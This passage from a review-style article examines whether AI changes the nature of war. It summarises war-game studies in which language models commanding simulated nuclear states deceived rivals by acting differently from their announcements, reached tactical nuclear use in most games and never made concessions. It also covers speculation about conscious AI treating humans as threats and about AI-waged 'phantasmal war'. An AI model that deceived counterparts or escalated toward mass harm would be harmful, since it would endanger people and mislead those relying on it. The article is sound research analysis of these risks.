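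Alloui-Cros says his conclusion holds only if people stay in control and are free to reject the machine's proposals. Payne could accept the whole argument on that condition, because humans would still be making strategy. They would disagree about how long the condition will hold. Alloui-Cros cites a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. But chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves their moves. If military AI improved in the same way, commanders would still be free to refuse its advice, but they would usually do worse when they did, so an army under pressure might stop refusing.

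### Would it take a more advanced AI?

Compagnoni's *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023) replies to Alloui-Cros and cites Payne mainly as an authority on AI. Compagnoni accepts that the AI of the time would not change the nature of war, but he thinks a conscious machine with abilities far beyond ours might.

Compagnoni begins with violence, and suggests that two perfectly rational machine commanders might manage the "war by algebra" that Clausewitz mentioned, in which two sides would compare their strength on paper instead of fighting. Clausewitz thought that passion made it impossible. The machines would calculate the likely result of a battle, agree on it, and each destroy the forces it would have lost. A human enemy could still force such a machine to fight by refusing to accept the calculation.

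The proposal requires each machine to rely on the other's figures, even though each would gain by exaggerating its own strength. Compagnoni does not solve this problem, so rational commanders could still fight to find out who was bluffing.

Compagnoni then turns to the trinity of chance, policy and passion. Chance might nearly disappear, because a superintelligent machine would suffer almost no friction compared with humans. Policy would weaken if humans controlled a superintelligent machine that was not conscious, because each side would have to prepare for relentless attack, and violence could escalate automatically. Passion might last the longest, because a conscious machine could value itself so highly that it saw any human activity as a threat, and could come to feel something like fear and hostility.

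His argument about chance is the weakest of these because he compares one superintelligent machine with human commanders. If two such machines fought, each would face an equally clever enemy, and neither could be sure what the other would do.

Compagnoni also considers wars between machines that have formed their own societies. He notes that humans do not wage war on apes or cats, and such machines might have no more reason to wage war on us. They might still fight one another for reasons we could not understand. He calls this "AGI-war" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and says it would have its own nature. The nature of human war would not have changed, because AGI-war would be a new and separate activity.

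Payne's threshold for change is much lower than Compagnoni's. It requires only that machines make strategic decisions, and that their way of deciding did not evolve as ours did. A machine could meet it without superintelligence or feelings, and Payne has already rejected the idea that change must wait for conscious machines.

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than either of them. He expects AI to exceed human abilities within about a decade and thinks it could then wage "phantasmal war". Such a war would target a society's shared sense of what is real, and the society might lose without knowing it had been at war. An AI might flood social media with convincing fakes, collapse financial markets and disable essential services, until people could no longer tell who was attacking them or whether a war was going on.

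Zweibelson also breaks with Clausewitz's picture of war as a recurring instrument of policy. He borrows the idea of an "eschatological" philosophy of war, in which history leads to one final conflict that ends war for good, from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. To the old religious and Marxist versions of this idea, Zweibelson adds a technological one, in which a race to build superhuman AI could produce a last war, after which humans would no longer be able to make war.

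Zweibelson, like Payne, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. In Zweibelson's view, a nuclear weapon does only what its makers designed it to do, while an advanced AI could choose new aims. Payne's contrast is about who makes the decisions, and he is less worried about machines turning on their owners.

Zweibelson supports his forecast mostly with imagined scenarios. In one, 80% of Taiwan's people stop opposing unification with China almost overnight, and the rest are people who rarely use social media or computers. He gives no evidence that any AI could change minds on that scale, and he accepts that AI cannot yet produce phantasmal conflict. His theory is also hard to test, because if people could lose such a war without noticing, a lack of evidence for one would not count against it. Payne's claim is more modest and easier to check, since researchers can put existing models in charge of a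 simulated crisis and compare their decisions with people's.

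## Do AI models reason about war differently from people?

Payne's thesis depends on machine strategists thinking differently from human ones. In 2018 he had to infer this difference from how machines come into being, but researchers can now put language models in charge of simulated crises and study their decisions. Payne has done this himself since 2025. The models share more human habits of mind than he had expected, but in the simulations they used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

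### Gains, losses and the wording of a choice

In 2018 Payne claimed that AI would not be loss-averse. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory also predicts that people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff, but gamble when they feel they are losing.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested this second prediction on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one scenario, a rival state has occupied disputed border land. The model can negotiate for a guaranteed half point of territory, match the rival's forces for a 50% chance of one point, or escalate for a 25% chance of two. Each option is worth half a point on average. Payne described the situation sometimes as a threat to the model's territory and sometimes as an opportunity to gain more.

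The models matched the rival's forces 75% of the time when they faced a loss, but only about a third of the time when they stood to gain. A crisis at sea produced a smaller gap in the same direction, and a business merger produced almost none. In a choice about careers, the models took fewer risks when they faced a loss, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models rarely took extreme action over territory or trade. In more than 700 decisions about international crises in English, they chose to escalate only once.

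The largest gap came from a sports scenario, in which the models chose an all-out attack 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left and 1% of the time when it was level. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a sensible coach would take more risks when far behind.

Payne then removed the stories and gave two of the models the same choices in mathematical symbols. They judged the options equal in 396 of 400 cases. When he made them choose, they always took the certain payoff, whether it was a gain or an avoided loss. He concludes that the models absorbed the bias along with human language. In the military scenarios, OpenAI's o3 usually worked out that the options had the same average value, but the wording still influenced its choice.

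These results count against the general idea that machines would be free of human biases. They bear less directly on loss aversion, because Payne measured how much risk the models took, not how large a gain they would require in exchange for a given loss. Still, a model that takes more risks to hold territory than to win it would restore some of the defender's advantage that Payne had expected AI to remove.

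Later work suggests that the framing effect depends on how much information the model is given. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without extra information, all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the question mentioned losses. Extra information cut GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's gap grew slightly. If this carries over to war, framing would matter most early in a crisis, when leaders know least.

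Emotional appeals may influence models less than people. Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether models would apply a rule despite a persuasive story, and found them "remarkably" stable across 162 scenarios. Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, found that induced emotion affected models subtly, and in different ways from people. Payne takes a different view, citing research that suggests language can carry emotional biases too, including his own 2026 working paper, *Emotional framing and language model decision-making*.

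### Playing against a rival

Strategy involves an opponent, unlike a choice between gambles, so for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, because each can later punish the other for defecting. The tournaments were "evolutionary", meaning successful strategies became more common as play went on.

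Across nearly 32,000 decisions, each company's models had a recognisable style. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous among hostile players. Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. The models' written reasons covered what the other player was doing and how long the game might last. Such reasoning is closer to human strategy than to the chimpanzees' play in the guessing game.

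### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. At the nuclear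 levels, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

Much of the models' behaviour would be familiar to a historian of the Cold War. Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but did more than it had announced once the crisis became serious. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from its rivals than they showed, which Payne compares to the wishful thinking of leaders before the First World War. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool. No model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, and models read their rivals' accidental escalations as deliberate. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception.

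Payne prompted some of this by requiring the models to assess their rival's credibility and how well the rival could predict them. But he did not tell them to deceive, and the patterns of deception differed between models.

The models' use of force has fewer historical parallels. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike (an attack on a military target with smaller weapons), and in 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. The 95% figure may slightly overstate nuclear use, because Payne included every action above a tactical strike on his scale, and some of those were threats. Nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included mere warnings, and less often after actions at or above the level of a tactical strike.

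Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical-strike level or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both by accident |
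| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins in the table exclude games against a copy of the same model. Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's play more than any other model's. Without a deadline, it avoided escalation and lost every game against another model, but with one it reached the tactical-strike level every time and won 75% of its games. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes while Gemini was predicting a conventional offensive.

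Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a stage of training that rewards a model for answers human raters prefer. On this view, the training made GPT-5.2 slower to escalate but did not prevent it from escalating. Even under a deadline, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

GPT-5.2's change under pressure may be more humanlike than it looks. Prospect theory predicts that people who face a certain loss will gamble to avoid it, and GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The deadline may not have been the only cause of the change, because some of the scenarios to which Payne gave deadlines also threatened the state with destruction.

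A model chose to start only one of the three all-out nuclear wars. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that an enemy attack was imminent and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In the other two wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. One weakness is that his accidents could only make an action more violent, whereas in reality orders can also get lost and weapons can fail to launch.

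### Why was the nuclear taboo so weak?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this to a taboo, a shared sense that using one would be abhorrent. In an article for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the models showed little "horror or revulsion" at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though he had reminded them of its effects. They treated attacks on cities as a serious threshold, but they treated tactical nuclear weapons as one more step in escalation, whereas human leaders have so far refused to use even those.

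Payne offers two explanations. The first is that the models feel no fear. Fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and if the nuclear taboo rests partly on such feelings, a machine without them may not inherit it. This would support his thesis, because the restraint the models lack would come from having a body. The second is that the human record is too short to judge by, since nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and we know only the crises that ended without their use. People might also break the taboo under enough pressure, in which case the models would differ from us less than they seem to.

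Tong Zhao of Princeton University also suggested, in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. A model loses nothing when it loses a simulated city, and it may recognize the scenario as a game. But people who play war games lose nothing either, so testing this explanation requires a comparison with human players.

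Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' choices reflect their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted picture of how leaders think. Panda and Reddie admit that they cannot be sure of this, since nobody can yet trace a model's choice back to its training data.

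The game itself also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game, so a model that made a concession usually lost territory. In one scenario, the models were told that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that they had to consider all options. The game's design explains some of the escalation, but not why the models never made even a symbolic concession in 21 games.

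### How would people have played?

Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show how far the models differ from people in the same position. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as war games, whose purpose is to study human judgement. Their objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but it is no reason to avoid using them to test his thesis, which is about how machines decide.

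*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both played through the same crisis between American warships and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They could choose from 21 actions over two moves, none of them nuclear.

In a study by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 took 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts by this measure. On the first move, the models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon select targets. Payne cites the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, while Lamparth and colleagues write only that they "can be" significantly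 more aggressive.

The clearest difference was that the simulated players rarely disagreed with each other. Lamparth and colleagues describe the players' discussions as a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its whole team were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did. Human temperament matters a great deal in Payne's account of strategy, and these models could describe temperament but did not act on it. But the models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold more realistic discussions.

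Payne's models took up the characters he gave them. He described one leader as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" style, and Gemini repeated that phrase when it explained its own strategy. Some of Gemini's apparent personality may therefore come from Payne's character description. He replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. He also made the models' memory partly like a person's. They saw the rival's last five turns, but serious betrayals stayed in view for longer, as intense experiences do for people. Any grudges in the models' play were therefore partly a result of his design.

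A newer and much larger test produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

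The 1.9% and 95% figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of decisions and the second a share of games. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.981³¹). With a 9% chance per decision, about 95% would. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how a choice made only occasionally can become almost certain to occur at least once in a long game.

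Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. This makes it risky to attribute a fixed strategic personality to any model from its 14 appearances in Payne's tournament. Payne acknowledges that he ran too few games to be confident of every pattern and that newer models would soon replace the ones he used, as they now have.

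### Are language models "encultured"?

Payne ties the "psychological essence" of strategy to minds shaped by evolution, a body and culture. Language models did not evolve and have no living body, but they learned from a vast record of human culture, and Payne now thinks they picked up human ways of judging risk from it. He borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "language games", in which the meaning of words depends on the activity they are part of. On this account, a model's attitude to risk depends on whether it is using the language of border disputes or of careers.

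Language also seems to matter. When Payne translated the border dispute into French, the models escalated 12 times in about 250 decisions, compared with once in more than 700 in English. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. That result may reflect the memory of Hiroshima, or the models may behave differently in a language in which they have had less training.

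Some habits that psychologists trace to the brain also appear in models. For example, people are more willing to wait for a reward when it is large, which psychologists have attributed to self-control and the brain's reward system. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports similar sensitivities in language models, which have no reward system of that kind. A body may be needed for such a habit to develop originally, but a model can apparently learn it from human writing.

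Models still learn about war differently from people. A child learns what a threat means partly by being afraid, and a general learns about war partly from seeing people die. A model learns only from the written record, and its developers then train it to give the answers they prefer. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models in early war games, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased. Those early models did not learn from human writing, which suggests that the written record alone may not explain why newer models escalate.

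These findings weaken the contrast that Payne drew in 2018, when he could treat AI as foreign to human culture as well as to human biology. How much this matters depends on whether, by a different kind of mind, he means one that behaves differently or one that has a different origin. In the experiments, the models acted like people in some ways and not in others, and the mixture changed with the model, the wording and the deadline. A language model has a different origin however human its decisions look, so no war game could refute a claim about origin.
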